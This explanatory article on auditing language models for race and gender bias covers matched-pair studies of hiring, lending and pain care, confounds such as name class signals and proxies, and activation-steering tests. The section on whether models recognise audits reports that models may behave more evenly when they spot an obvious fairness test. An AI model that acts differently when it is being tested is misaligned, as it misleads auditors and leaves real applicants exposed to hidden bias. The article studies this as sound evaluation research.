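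*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024) used real applications from 801 candidates for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. The researchers obtained the files, which included résumés and recorded interviews, through a public records request. They made eight versions of each file, one for every combination of four races and two genders. Each version had a new name with matching titles and pronouns. They also replaced the applicant's college and removed other clues to race or gender, such as references to a husband or wife.

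Before comparing ratings, Gaebler and colleagues asked the models to identify the race and gender of the invented applicants. The answers usually matched the intended group more than 90 percent of the time, although some weaker models often gave no usable answer. This check matters because a model that does not detect an applicant's race or gender will appear fair whether or not it is biased.

The researchers then had eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral rate each applicant from 1 to 5. The models generally rated women above men and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants above White ones. The differences were moderate, roughly a tenth of a standard deviation, and Mistral's models showed smaller racial differences than the others. In further tests with GPT-3.5, the pattern remained when the researchers reworded the instructions, left out the interviews or told the model to follow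 guidance on employment discrimination.

Before changing any names, Gaebler and colleagues compared the ratings that GPT-3.5 gave to the original applicants. A larger share of Black and Hispanic applicants than of White applicants received the top rating, but a larger share of White applicants received at least a 4. As with the mortgage software, unequal results alone were not enough to establish bias, so the researchers needed the paired files to show that race and gender affected the ratings.

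A more recent test found no clear preference. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) put 40 names on each of 12 job applications, 12 credit applications and 12 emergency patient cases, and asked five current models to judge them. None of their 36 planned comparisons between White applicants and other groups was significant after they corrected for the number of tests. In hiring, the models shortlisted applicants with Black names 0.2 points less often than those with White names, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.5 points less to 0.2 points more. Applicants with Black names scored 0.047 points higher on a five-point rating scale, but this difference was not significant after the correction.

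Larger audits can detect smaller gaps. In Gao and colleagues' study, GPT-4o-mini's gap of 0.61 points had a standard error of about 0.13 points. With only 1,000 pairs, the standard error would have been about 0.6 points, and the gap would have been indistinguishable from zero. A small audit that finds no gap may therefore be consistent with a large audit that finds a slight preference.

### Pain management

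Studies of American hospitals and clinics have found that Black and Hispanic patients receive less treatment for pain than White patients, so a model trained on medical writing might learn to do the same. Young and Matthews tested for this in November 2026 with 17 models, some in several configurations, and collected 58,080 answers in the main study. They used six cases of their own and 50 written by a clinician. Each patient appeared as a man and a woman of each of four races, with the identity either stated or suggested by a name. The models rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and decided whether to offer an opioid.

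In an earlier trial, the researchers included each patient's own pain rating in the case, and the models copied that number in 61 to 100 percent of their answers. Copying gives both patients in a matched pair the same number, which would have hidden any bias in the models' own judgement. The researchers therefore removed the ratings and described the patient's behaviour instead, such as pacing the room or lying still in the dark.

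The audit compared each of the other seven identities with a White man who had the same condition. None of the 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction for the total number of tests. Under a less strict correction within each model, six differences were significant, all favouring Black patients. For example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rated the pain of Black men 0.15 points higher than that of White men. With reasoning switched on, it also offered opioids to Black men 10 percentage points more often than to White men.

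An imprecise test can miss a large effect, so a lack of significant differences does not show that the models treated patients equally. Young and Matthews also checked whether the data could rule out differences above a chosen size. They counted two groups as equivalent if the 90 percent confidence interval for the difference between them lay within that limit. For the clinician's 50 cases, 237 of the 238 comparisons of pain ratings met this criterion with a limit of a quarter of a point.

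The evidence on opioids was weaker. For nine of the 238 comparisons, the researchers could not rule out a difference of more than 10 percentage points in how often the model offered an opioid. Several configurations also left little room for a difference to appear. For instance, Llama 3.3 70B offered an opioid to every White man whose race was stated, so it could not have offered one more often to any other group.

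The choice of model affected the recommendations far more than the patient's race or sex did. When the prompt stated race and sex, one model recommended the high opioid dose for the White male patient in 6 percent of its answers, and another in 93 percent. A hospital could therefore choose a model that treats every group alike and still expose all its patients to poor prescribing.

### Findings that point in opposite directions

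The hiring audits have produced conflicting results even for what appears to be the same model. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White and male names, but Gaebler and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 gave higher ratings to women and minority applicants. The studies may have used different versions, and their tasks differed. Gao and colleagues asked the model for a yes or no on a short profile for an entry-level job, while Gaebler and colleagues asked it to rate a teacher's full application. To test whether the school district's diversity might explain their result, Gaebler and colleagues replaced its name with that of a mostly White district in West Virginia. The model still rated women and minority applicants higher.

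The results for newer models also conflict. Qwen3.5-397B favoured Black names by 1.04 points in Gao and colleagues' study. Vohra and Ravikiran tested five models, including this one, and found no significant preference in the combined results. An average across models could hide a preference in one of them, so this conflict is weaker than the one over GPT-3.5.

Other audits found that models released in 2024 disadvantaged Black applicants. Cook and Kazinnik found that Mistral v0.3 charged Black borrowers higher interest, and Nguyen and Tan found that Gemma 2B admitted fewer university applicants with Black names. Vohra and Ravikiran also cite three hiring audits from 2024 that found penalties for minority applicants. The idea that older models favour White people and newer ones favour Black people therefore fits Gao and colleagues' data better than it fits the evidence as a whole. The audits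 used different models, tasks, names and questions, and any of these differences could affect which group was favoured. An employer cannot safely predict which group a model will favour from its release date or from an audit of a different task.

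## What can mislead a matched-pair audit?

Some of the conflict between audits may come from the audits themselves. A model may respond to something other than race when an auditor changes a name, and an audit may miss a bias the model has.

### What a name conveys

A hiring model that prefers Greg to DaQuan may be responding to social class. *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?* (Gaddis, 2017) used New York state birth records to separate what names signal about race from what they signal about class. For each of the names DaQuan and Jabari, about 92 percent of the children had Black mothers. But only 12.8 percent of the DaQuan mothers had any college education, compared with 56.8 percent of the Jabari mothers.

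Gaddis then asked 7,881 people which race they associated with various names. They identified Black names as Black 91.8 percent of the time when the names were typically given by the least educated Black mothers, and 59.5 percent of the time when they were typically given by the most educated. Auditors therefore face a trade-off, because the names that signal race most clearly also tend to signal a poorer background. Only 18.9 percent of Black children born in the state from 1994 to 2012 had a first name that was more common among the children of Black mothers than those of White mothers, so the results of an audit that uses distinctive names may not apply to a Black applicant called Ashley or Joshua.

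Names can signal class, foreignness and age as well as race. *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class* (Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues, 2022) reports five surveys with 11,530 respondents, in which Americans assumed that people with Black or Hispanic names had less education and income than people with White names. Respondents placed Black names in a lower class even when they knew the person had a public university degree. An Ivy League degree reduced the difference but didn't remove it. In *Validated names for experimental studies on race and ethnicity* (Crabtree, Kim and colleagues, 2023), respondents thought people with Hispanic names were about 20 percentage points less likely to be US citizens than people with White names. Johfre found that most of 228 American names signal age, and that people are much more likely to read older-sounding names as White.

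People may guess social class from names in a survey without acting on those guesses at work. Bertrand and Mullainathan found little evidence that employers in their experiment inferred social class from names, but a language model may respond differently.

An auditor of a model can test for this by varying class and race separately. Suppose a model gives these average scores to the same résumé:

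| | Name typical of educated parents | Name typical of less educated parents |
|---|---|---|
| **White name** | 80 | 77 |
| **Black name** | 80 | 77 |

The model responds only to class, but an auditor who compared the White name in the first column with the Black name in the second would find a 3-point gap and might attribute it to race.

Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues point out that assuming Black people are poor may be part of how racial discrimination works. If so, controlling for the class signal in names would hide some of that discrimination. They recommend that researchers decide which effect they want to measure and test the names beforehand.

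A model may also fail to recognize the race or gender that a prompt is meant to indicate. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, sent 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice to three language models. They indicated the user's race with a first name, African American dialect, an earlier conversation or an explicit statement. When asked to infer the user's race from these prompts, Llama 3.1 identified users with Black names as Black only 5 to 11 percent of the time, depending on the list of names. GPT-5.2 did so 9 to 36 percent of the time. Both models were right more than 99 percent of the time when the prompt stated that the user was Black.

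Gaebler and colleagues had much more success when they asked models to identify the race of invented applicants, but the applicants' files contained clues besides their names. A model that can identify a name's likely race when asked may still ignore it when answering a question about overtime pay. An auditor should therefore test recognition with the audit's own prompts.

The type of signal can change which group appears to benefit. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, Tonneau and colleagues found at least two signals of race that clearly pointed in opposite directions. If the direction shown by most signals was correct, an audit with a single signal would have been wrong about race 32.4 percent of the time and about gender 22.6 percent of the time. The majority may be wrong, but an auditor who tests only one signal wouldn't discover the disagreement. Tonneau and colleagues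 recommend testing several signals that real users would give and reporting the result for each.

### Traits the auditor cannot match

When pairs of young men applied for jobs in person as part of hiring audits, employers saw traits that the organisers hadn't matched. Heckman and Siegelman (1993) argued in *The Urban Institute Audit Studies* that if those traits vary more in one group than in the other, the difference can create a gap or hide one, even when the traits are equally good on average in both groups.

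Suppose an employer hires anyone who scores at least 10 points. The résumé earns a fixed number of points, and the interview adds or subtracts some. The average interview adjustment is zero for both groups, but its standard deviation is 1 point for White testers and 1.25 for Black testers:

| Résumé score | White testers hired | Black testers hired |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 16% | 21% |
| 10 | 50% | 50% |
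| 11 | 84% | 79% |

An employer can apply the same standard to everyone and still seem to favour Black testers if the organisers wrote weak résumés, or White testers if they wrote strong ones. Using more testers would measure this misleading gap more precisely but would not correct it.

Written applications don't fully solve this problem, because an employer may believe that ability varies more in one group and be more willing to consider its weaker candidates. *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* (Neumark, 2012) proposed sending résumés of different quality so that researchers can estimate this difference in variation separately from discrimination.

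The original objection doesn't apply to a model that sees only the file. The auditor can change the name and keep every other word the same, so if the model runs without randomness, any difference in its answers must come from the name. The model may adjust its scores by name because it has learned that outcomes vary more in one group, but that would still be reliance on the name, and the audit's result would be correct. Unrecorded traits matter again when a recruiter interviews the people on the model's shortlist, which an audit of the model doesn't cover.

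A matched-pair audit can also miss discrimination if its test files don't resemble real applications. Suppose a model deducts 2 points from applicants with Black names and shortlists everyone who scores at least 70. The deduction changes the decision only for applicants who would otherwise score at least 70 but less than 72. If 5 percent of real applicants fall in that range, the gap in shortlisting rates is 5 percentage points. But if all of the auditor's files score around 85, the audit will find no gap. The auditor should use realistic files and compare scores as well as decisions, if the scores are available.

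A model can also treat groups equally because it's bad at the task. A model that gave everyone a score of 75 would pass any matched-pair audit. In *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), Webster audited eight AI services that people might use to screen résumés. Several that seemed relatively unbiased couldn't tell relevant experience from irrelevant. Webster therefore recommends testing competence as well as bias, for instance by submitting résumés that don't fit the job.

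### How the auditor asks the question

The same models can appear to favour a group in one format and penalise it in another. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) gave 14 models 600 invented appeals for help with medical, housing or education costs. When the models rated each appeal from 1 to 5, those with Asian names scored 0.05 points higher than those with White names. When the models ranked several appeals side by side, those with Asian names came an average of 0.067 places lower than those with White names. Black names had a 0.09-point advantage in the ratings and no detectable effect in the rankings.

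Lukk also asked the models to divide $10,000 among several people. When the appeals were identical except for names suggesting different races, the typical model split the money equally every time. When the appeals also described different situations, making the comparison less obvious, it split the money equally only 2 percent of the time. The average gap between White people and other groups rose from $36 to $121. Lukk suggests that the models may have recognised the obvious comparisons as tests of bias and behaved more carefully. Some of the increase could also be noise, because unequal splits can differ between groups by chance and the calculation counts a difference in either direction as a gap.

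Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the reversal between ratings and rankings also occurred in hiring, lending and emergency medicine. They sent 40,726 requests to five models: Kimi K3, Qwen3.5-397B, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, and ranked applications in groups of four. The researchers compared Black, Hispanic and Asian names with White ones, and women with men. Repeating these four comparisons for each format and domain made 36 planned comparisons.

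None of the 36 tests was significant after correcting for their number. Without a correction, one or two would probably have been significant by chance. The main test, chosen in advance, was whether the gap between Black and White job applicants differed between ratings and rankings. The estimated difference was 0.01 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval −0.15 to 0.17), so this test alone could have missed a reversal as large as the one in the aid appeals.

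The study doesn't fully contradict Lukk. Vohra and Ravikiran focused on Black applicants, while Lukk's clearest reversal concerned Asian names. They also allowed ties, and noted that forcing an order might have changed the result. When they gave Lukk's original appeals to their five models, the two estimates had the same signs as Lukk's, but neither was distinguishable from zero.

### Can models recognise an audit?

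Vohra and Ravikiran used four kinds of ranking task to study whether the models recognised the test. They showed each model a request it had received and asked about its purpose, first with a list of possible answers and later as an open question:

| What differed among the four applications | Share of rankings with everyone tied | Called a fairness test when choosing from a list | Called a fairness test when answering freely |
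|---|---|---|---|
| Only the race that the name suggested | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Only a minor detail, such as a hobby | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Race and the quality of the application | 0% | 70% | 2% |
| Only the quality of the application | 0% | 74% | 5% |

The models almost always identified the obvious race comparisons, but they also labelled the hobby comparisons as fairness tests, and they tied the applicants in both cases. This weakens Lukk's suggestion that equal treatment is a special response to race and gender. Lukk based it partly on the fact that models rarely split money equally between people with different reasons for needing help, even when the comparison was obvious. But unlike a hobby, a reason for needing help is relevant to who should get the money. The models may treat applications equally whenever they detect no relevant difference.

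The experiment can't separate that explanation from test recognition, because the models recognised a test whenever the applications were otherwise identical. The question about purpose was also unreliable, because when the list of possible answers included "a test of fairness or demographic bias", the models chose it for 74 percent of the tasks in which race didn't vary. Their open-ended answers suggest that varying the quality of the applications hid the audit well.

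An auditor measuring preferences in rankings should use applications of different quality and give every group an equal share of strong and weak ones. A control with names from only one group helps show how large a gap can arise without any difference in race. Models may also respond differently when the whole prompt is more realistic, which is a separate question from how the applications differ.

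### Position and uneven groups

The order of the applications also affected the rankings. The first applicant listed gained 0.11 places, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest demographic effect was 0.049 standard deviations, but the difference between the two effects was too uncertain to establish that position mattered more. If an auditor always listed the White applicant first, the model's preference for the first applicant listed could look like a preference for White people. Vohra and Ravikiran avoided this by putting each race in each position equally often.

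The researchers also found a problem in one of their own checks. Their schedule had put the Black names on weaker applications, which made a rewording of the instructions appear to produce a large bias. After the rewording, applicants with Black names received an average rating of 3.01 and those with White names 3.43. Under the original wording, the same applications had already averaged 2.96 and 3.39, so the rewording changed the gap between Black and White names by only 0.01.

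An auditor who tests only some combinations of names and files can easily make this mistake. The simplest remedy is to put every name on every file. If that would take too many requests, each file should appear equally often with names from each group.

### What does a null result rule out?

A planted disparity helps to show whether an audit could have found a gap. The researcher adds a gap of known size to the results and sees whether the analysis recovers it. Vohra and Ravikiran did this with the medical rankings:

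| Planted gap | Estimated gap | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The analysis found the two larger gaps but couldn't distinguish the smaller ones from zero. The check also tested only the analysis, since the researchers changed the rankings and not the models. It can't show whether their prompts would bring out bias in a biased model.

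An equivalence test, which Young and Matthews also used, checks whether the data rule out a gap above a chosen limit, m. Its 90 percent confidence interval is approximately

estimated gap ± 1.645 × standard error.

If the whole interval lies between −m and +m, the test rules out a gap of m or more in either direction, with a 5 percent risk of error.

For job ratings, the estimated advantage for Black names was 0.047 points, with a standard error of 0.023, which gives an interval of about 0.01 to 0.08. Vohra and Ravikiran could therefore rule out an advantage as large as 0.090, the limit they had set to match the advantage Lukk found. But the interval excludes zero, so the data fit a small advantage for Black applicants better than exact equality. The result counts as null only because it was not significant after correction for 36 tests.

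How small a gap a ranking test can rule out depends on its sample size. For hiring, the original 150 groups of four applications per model couldn't rule out a gap of 0.067 places, the limit for this test. After seeing that result, the researchers added 600 groups. The combined estimate was 0.008 places with a standard error of 0.027, which ruled out any gap larger than 0.052. They didn't extend the lending and medical rankings, which could reliably detect only gaps of at least 0.132 and 0.232 places respectively, so the lack of a significant result there is much weaker evidence of equal treatment.

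The limit should depend on the decision at stake. Vohra and Ravikiran wanted to test an earlier finding, so they used the size of that finding as their limit. A company that screens a million applicants might care about a much smaller gap and would need a larger audit to rule it out.

### Can race be changed on its own?

Some scholars reject the assumption behind matched pairs that an auditor can change a person's race while keeping everything else the same. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination*, argues that race is a social category made up of the meanings and unequal relationships that a society attaches to groups. On this account, an experiment with names doesn't isolate race from those meanings, because a name such as Lakisha signals race only through them.

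In *What's Sex Got to Do with Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) similarly argue that some of the things researchers often draw as effects of sex in causal diagrams are part of what it means to be a man or a woman in a particular society. If so, it doesn't make sense to imagine changing someone's sex while keeping those things fixed.

Suppose an auditor starts with a résumé from Emily, who attended a women's college and captained a women's rugby team. Changing only the name to Michael makes the résumé very unusual. If the auditor also changes the college and the team, the two résumés may differ in prestige as well as gender. Gaebler and colleagues faced such choices when they replaced colleges and removed references to husbands and wives.

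*Race as a Bundle of Sticks* (Sen and Wasow, 2016) treats race as a combination of elements, such as skin colour, dialect, names and neighbourhood. Researchers can't change the whole combination, but they can still run experiments that change some of its elements and measure the effects. *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics* (Greiner and Rubin, 2011) instead studies the effect of the race that a decision-maker perceives, which an experiment can change even though it can't change anyone's race.

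In a software audit, the auditor can replace "Emily" with "Lakisha", run the model again, and measure the difference in its output. The critics' objection leaves that measurement intact but undermines the conclusion that race changed the score, because deciding which changes count requires a judgement about what race is.

Tonneau and colleagues found that names, dialect and explicit statements had different and sometimes opposite effects, which supports treating race as a bundle of elements. No single number from their experiment could serve as the effect of race. Under Sen and Wasow's approach, an auditor would report each element's effect separately, but the approach doesn't determine which elements to include.

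In seven of the nine combinations of model and task, the race that the model inferred helped predict its answer, more so than the race the researchers had signalled. GPT-5.2 recommended salaries $1,239 higher when it inferred that the user was Black rather than White, compared with a difference of $238 for the signalled race. The researchers couldn't assign the model's inference at random, so this correlation doesn't prove that the inference changed the answer.

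An audit that tests only for perceived race would miss some effects. OLMo 2, the third model, never identified a user as Black from African American dialect, yet rewriting a request in that dialect changed its average answers by 4 to 8 percent. Someone who regards dialect as part of race would call this a racial effect even though the model showed no sign of having inferred race. The auditor should therefore report exactly what changed, such as "a typically Black first name" or "African American dialect", and argue separately that it counts as race.

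### Proxies that stay the same in both files

A matched-pair audit can't detect the effect of any proxy that it leaves unchanged. The bank's postcode model adds 3.5 percentage points of risk to both versions of an eastern application and none to either version of a western one, so changing the name reveals no gap, however many pairs the auditor submits.

Real Black and White applicants would still receive different treatment on average. If the two postcodes have equal numbers of applicants, with the same racial mix as the bank's past borrowers, 89 percent of Black applicants and 18 percent of White applicants live in the east. The postcode adds 3.5 × 0.89 = 3.1 points to the average Black applicant's risk and 3.5 × 0.18 = 0.6 points to the average White applicant's.

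Unchanged clues can also weaken the effect of the signal the auditor changes. Suppose a file lists a historically Black college and years of work for a Black community group. A model might infer that the applicant is Black whether the name is Greg or Jamal. If it penalises applicants it takes to be Black, it will penalise both versions, and the audit will find little difference. Removing those clues makes the name stand out more, but it also removes information the model would use in practice.

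The auditor could change the postcode and keep the name, which would reveal the 3.5 points. Whether this shows the model using the postcode as a substitute for race depends on the definition of proxy use. Changing one input at a time also works poorly when a model combines many weak clues, because each change may hardly affect the score. Changing all the clues together would reveal a larger effect, but if some of them were also relevant to the decision, the two files would no longer describe equally qualified applicants.

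## Why can the two tests give different answers about the same model?

A matched-pair audit changes the application, while an internal concept test changes the model's activations. The two must agree when the internal test replaces all of a layer's activations with those from the changed application. Suppose that swapping a White name for a Black one lowers an applicant's score by 1 point. If a tester keeps the White name but replaces every activation in one layer with those from the Black version, the score also falls by 1 point, because the later layers depend only on that layer. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proves that this holds exactly when the two versions have the same length and each layer reads only the one before it.

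Internal tests usually move a layer's activations along one direction rather than replacing the whole layer. They often move them much further than changing the applicant's name would. The direction may also come from other applicants or unrelated texts. The audit changes only some of the inputs that could reveal race. Four small models show how these choices lead to different answers.

In each model, the activation g is a group signal, normally +1 for Black applicants and −1 for White applicants, and m is merit. The auditor changes only the name on each application. The tester measures the score's sensitivity to a tiny step along the concept direction, then tries a large step of 10, five times the normal difference between the groups.

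### A signal that could matter but doesn't

Suppose the score is

score = m − max(0, g − 3).

The last term is zero unless g exceeds 3, and no real applicant's signal is that high. Swapping names only moves g between −1 and +1, so the score doesn't change. A tiny change in g from either value doesn't affect the score either. But adding 10 to a Black applicant's signal raises g from 1 to 11, which lowers the score by 11 − 3 = 8 points.

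Makelov and colleagues call a signal like this dormant, meaning that replacing its value with one from another real input has almost no effect, but some other value would change the output substantially. The large step changes the score because it pushes the signal outside its normal range, which the name swap doesn't do. Within that range the score stays the same, so this model doesn't rely on race.

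The large step also affects the score in only one direction. Adding 10 to a White applicant's signal lowers the score by 6 points, but subtracting 10 from any applicant's signal doesn't change it. Tripathy and Buckmann interpreted a similar asymmetry in a mortgage model as hidden bias. In this example, the asymmetry comes entirely from signal values that no applicant produces.

A developer may still have reason to monitor the model for a dormant signal, because new instructions or further training could push the signal past 3. But a dormant signal isn't evidence that the model treats Black applicants worse now. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* objects to calling such effects illusions, because they reveal something real about the network's structure. Both sides could accept that, in this example, the pathway exists but no applicant activates it.

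They also disagree about how to detect the problem. The reply shows that Makelov and colleagues' check, which removes the part of a direction that can't affect later calculations, can reject a real signal. In a simple network with three activations, only one of which carries the input to the output, the check removes 80 percent of that activation's effect.

A change to a model's activations doesn't have to be large to switch on a dormant pathway. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that sorts inputs into two classes, A and B. One of its activations is always 0 or 1 for real inputs. Adding the average difference between the classes to the activations of a certain B input sets that activation to −0.5. The added difference has an ordinary length, but it produces a combination of activations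 that never occurs naturally. This switches on a later unit that stays off for every real input, and that unit alone changes the decision to A.

### A signal that comes from a proxy

Now suppose the score is

score = m − 0.5g,

and the model computes g from the postcode alone, as +1 in the east and −1 in the west. Swapping names has no effect. The sensitivity is −0.5, and the large step lowers the score by 5 points. If the auditor also changes the postcode from west to east, g rises by 2 and the score falls by 1 point.

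The difference would affect real applicants. If 89 percent of Black applicants and 18 percent of White applicants live in the east, as in the bank's two postcodes, the average signal is 0.78 for Black applicants and −0.64 for White applicants, so Black applicants would score about 0.7 points lower on average than equally qualified White applicants.

The internal test finds this effect only if the concept direction comes from applicants whose postcodes differ. If the tester compares applications that differ only in name, as Tripathy and Buckmann did, g is the same in both versions and the direction leaves it out. The internal test would then miss the postcode for the same reason the audit does.

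Whether this model relies on race depends on whether g counts as a signal for race or only for location. Datta and colleagues describe a bank that favours certain postcodes, perhaps suburban ones, in a way unrelated to race. Changing an applicant's postcode would alter that bank's decisions too, so an auditor needs to test many postcodes and check whether the favoured ones have fewer Black residents.

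### A direction that mixes race with income

In this model the score is the applicant's income, i, and g has no effect. Suppose the Black applicants among the concept examples earned 1.5 units less on average than the White applicants. The difference between the group averages is then −1.5 for income and 2 for g. Scaling this difference to length 1 gives the direction (−0.6, 0.8).

Every applicant then has a sensitivity of −0.6, and the large step lowers every score by 6 points. Both effects come from income, because of the entanglement Nicolson and colleagues warn about. A name swap correctly shows no effect.

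Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a trained classifier may also make this mistake, using a correlated feature even when g alone separates the groups perfectly. The proof covers classifiers that place the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on each side. Suppose those examples are a Black applicant at (−0.75, 1) and a White applicant at (0.75, −1). A boundary based only on g is 1 unit from each of them, but a tilted boundary that also uses income is 1.25 units away, so training produces the tilted one.

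Erasure can make matters worse. Removing the direction v from the activations h gives

h′ = h − (h · v)v,

which changes the income activation from i to 0.64i + 0.48g. The score now depends on race, and a Black applicant scores 0.96 points higher than a White applicant with the same income. A tester who saw the scores change might conclude that the original model relied on race, when the erasure had caused the reliance. Kumar and colleagues illustrate the same failure with a classifier that predicts profession and becomes unfair after the removal of a poorly estimated gender direction.

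### Effects that cancel out

Finally, suppose the score is

score = m + 0.5 × g × e,

where e is +1 for half of the jobs and −1 for the rest. Changing a White name to a Black one raises the score by 1 point for half of the jobs and lowers it by 1 point for the others. Every score changes, but the average gap is zero. The sensitivities are +0.5 and −0.5, so they also average zero, and the TCAV score is 0.5.

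If the auditor and the tester report only these averages, they will both wrongly conclude that the model is fair. Cyberey and colleagues' proposed method has this weakness because it passes a model whose average sensitivity is close enough to zero.

### The four models side by side

| Model | Score | Change after name swap | Sensitivity | TCAV score | Change after a step of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
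| Dormant signal | m − max(0, g − 3) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −8 for Black applicants, −6 for White |
| Postcode | m − 0.5g | 0, or −1 if the postcode also changes from west to east | −0.5 | 0 | −5 |
| Income | i | 0 | −0.6 | 0 | −6 |
| Job-dependent | m + 0.5ge | +1 or −1, average 0 | +0.5 or −0.5, average 0 | 0.5 | +5 or −5, average 0 |

The name swap gives the same result for the dormant, postcode and income models, and the large step makes all three look biased against Black applicants. The TCAV score is also the same for all three, at 0. Schnoor and colleagues interpret scores near 0 as negative influence and scores near 0.5 as neutral. Those interpretations are wrong for the dormant and income models, where race has no influence, and for the job-dependent model, where race has a large influence.

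The job-dependent model is the only one of the four that relies on race under any definition of a proxy. It is also the only one with a neutral TCAV score.

### Checks that tell them apart

Four checks would separate these cases:

- Keep steering within the range that real applicants produce. In the dormant model, moving g from −1 to +1 leaves the score unchanged.
- Compare the concept direction with placebo directions of the same length, including some that represent other differences between applicants. In the income model, a direction for low income has a larger effect than the supposed direction for race.
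- Change likely proxies in the audit as well as names. In the postcode model, this reveals the gap of 1 point.
- Report effects separately for subgroups. In the job-dependent model, the average gap hides opposite effects in different jobs.

Steering often fails the range check. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) steered a Qwen model to put verbs into the past tense and a Llama model to translate English into Spanish. The vectors that worked were, respectively, 77 and 26 times as long as the typical natural change in the activations, while vectors of natural length had little effect. Both tasks are very different from hiring or lending, but the results show that successful steering may not reproduce anything the model normally does.

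The natural range also depends on which texts the tester uses to measure it. Cyberey and colleagues scale their steering to the range of gender signals in a separate set of texts, many with strongly gendered language. That range may be wider than the one a name produces in a loan application. The matched pairs from an audit would give a more relevant range, since they show how far the activations move when only the name changes.

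Replacing the whole layer is a further check, because it must have the same effect as swapping the name. Suppose replacing one direction lowers the score by 3 points, but replacing the whole layer lowers it by only 1. The remaining activations must then raise it by about 2. Tanyel and Ayvaz found a similar excess in a small Qwen model that judged film reviews, where replacing one learned direction in the final activations changed the answer three times as much as replacing all of them. They attribute most such excesses to training methods that reward a larger effect, so a large effect by itself is weak evidence that a direction carries the concept.

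A placebo direction must be as long as the direction it is compared with, since a shorter one can have less effect for that reason alone. In the dormant model, moving g by 10, five times the normal difference of 2, lowers a Black applicant's score by 8 points. A placebo that points in the same direction but is a tenth as long moves g by only 1 and has no effect. Tripathy and Buckmann's placebos, which came from pairs of names of the same race, were much shorter than their race vector, so the placebos' weaker effects don't show that race was responsible. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) avoids this problem by scaling five random directions to the length of the steering vector.

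However, random placebos can't rule out entanglement. In a layer with 3,072 activations, a random direction of length 1 would typically change the income activation by about 0.014. The entangled direction changes it by 0.6, so it would easily pass a comparison with random directions. A tester should therefore also include meaningful directions, such as one that separates low earners from high earners of the same race.

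Shih and colleagues found that the Llama model responded selectively to the steering direction for its task, but the Qwen model also responded to several other non-random directions of the same length. The success of Qwen's steering vector therefore doesn't show that the intended direction was special.

Subgroup results need caution because an auditor who examines enough subgroups will find apparent effects by chance. With 20 independent tests at the usual 5 percent threshold, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. The auditor can guard against this by choosing the subgroups in advance or by confirming any surprising result on new applications. If nobody knows which jobs to separate, the auditor can compare how much the score changes within each pair with how much it changes when the model scores the same application twice.

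## What happened when both tests were run on the same language models?

Three studies have applied both tests to the same language models. In the first two, steering often changed decisions far more than changing the applicant's stated gender or name did. In the third, matched pairs revealed large gaps in hiring, and neutralising the models' internal signals for race and gender removed most of those gaps.

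### Gender in credit scoring

Cyberey and colleagues asked language models whether each of 1,000 German borrowers was a good or bad credit risk, and recorded the probability of the answer "Bad". In the matched-pair audit, each profile gave the borrower's gender as female or male. In the steering audit, the profile gave the gender as unknown, and the researchers moved the activations along a gender direction instead. The position on that direction, λ, ran from −1 at the masculine end to +1 at the feminine end in steps of 0.2. They then fitted a straight line to the results:

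probability of "Bad" = a + b × λ,

where the slope b is the model's sensitivity to gender. For Llama 3.1 8B, b was −5.11 percentage points, so moving one unit towards "female" lowered the predicted risk by about 5 points. Stating that the borrower was a woman instead of a man lowered it by only 0.69 points.

The researchers then ran another matched-pair audit. They left out the stated gender and gave each profile first names from US government records, ranging from almost exclusively male to almost exclusively female. Between names at the two extremes, the gap for Llama was 4.26 points, close to the steering result. They concluded that steering had found a real risk of bias that the first audit missed.

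| Model | Stated gender | Steering slope | Most gendered names | Slightly less gendered names included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.69 | −5.11 | −4.26 | −1.26 |
| Ministral 8B | −1.16 | −2.36 | −2.94 | −1.02 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.30 or −1.78 | −1.17 | −0.91 | −1.03 |
| Fin-Llama3 8B | +1.10 | −3.66 | −1.84 | −0.44 |

Negative figures mean women received lower risk predictions than men. The paper gives two figures for stated gender in Qwen, but both are larger than the steering slope, so steering revealed no hidden bias in that model. The strongest evidence for using steering comes from Fin-Llama3, a version of Llama with extra training on financial texts. In that model, stated gender suggested a bias against women, while steering and names both suggested the opposite.

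The close match for Llama depends partly on the units. A matched-pair gap compares a woman with a man, but the slope measures the change over only one unit of λ, half the tested range. Across the full range, steering lowered the predicted risk by about 10.2 points, more than twice the largest gap from names.

To predict a gap from the slope, an auditor would need to know how far apart the two versions of an application are on the gender direction. If the most gendered names were 0.83 units apart, the slope would predict a gap of 5.11 × 0.83 = 4.2 points, about what the researchers observed. To match the gap observed for the words "female" and "male", those words would have to be only 0.14 units apart, although they indicate gender more clearly than any name. The model may respond differently when gender is explicit, but then a single slope can't describe how it treats women.

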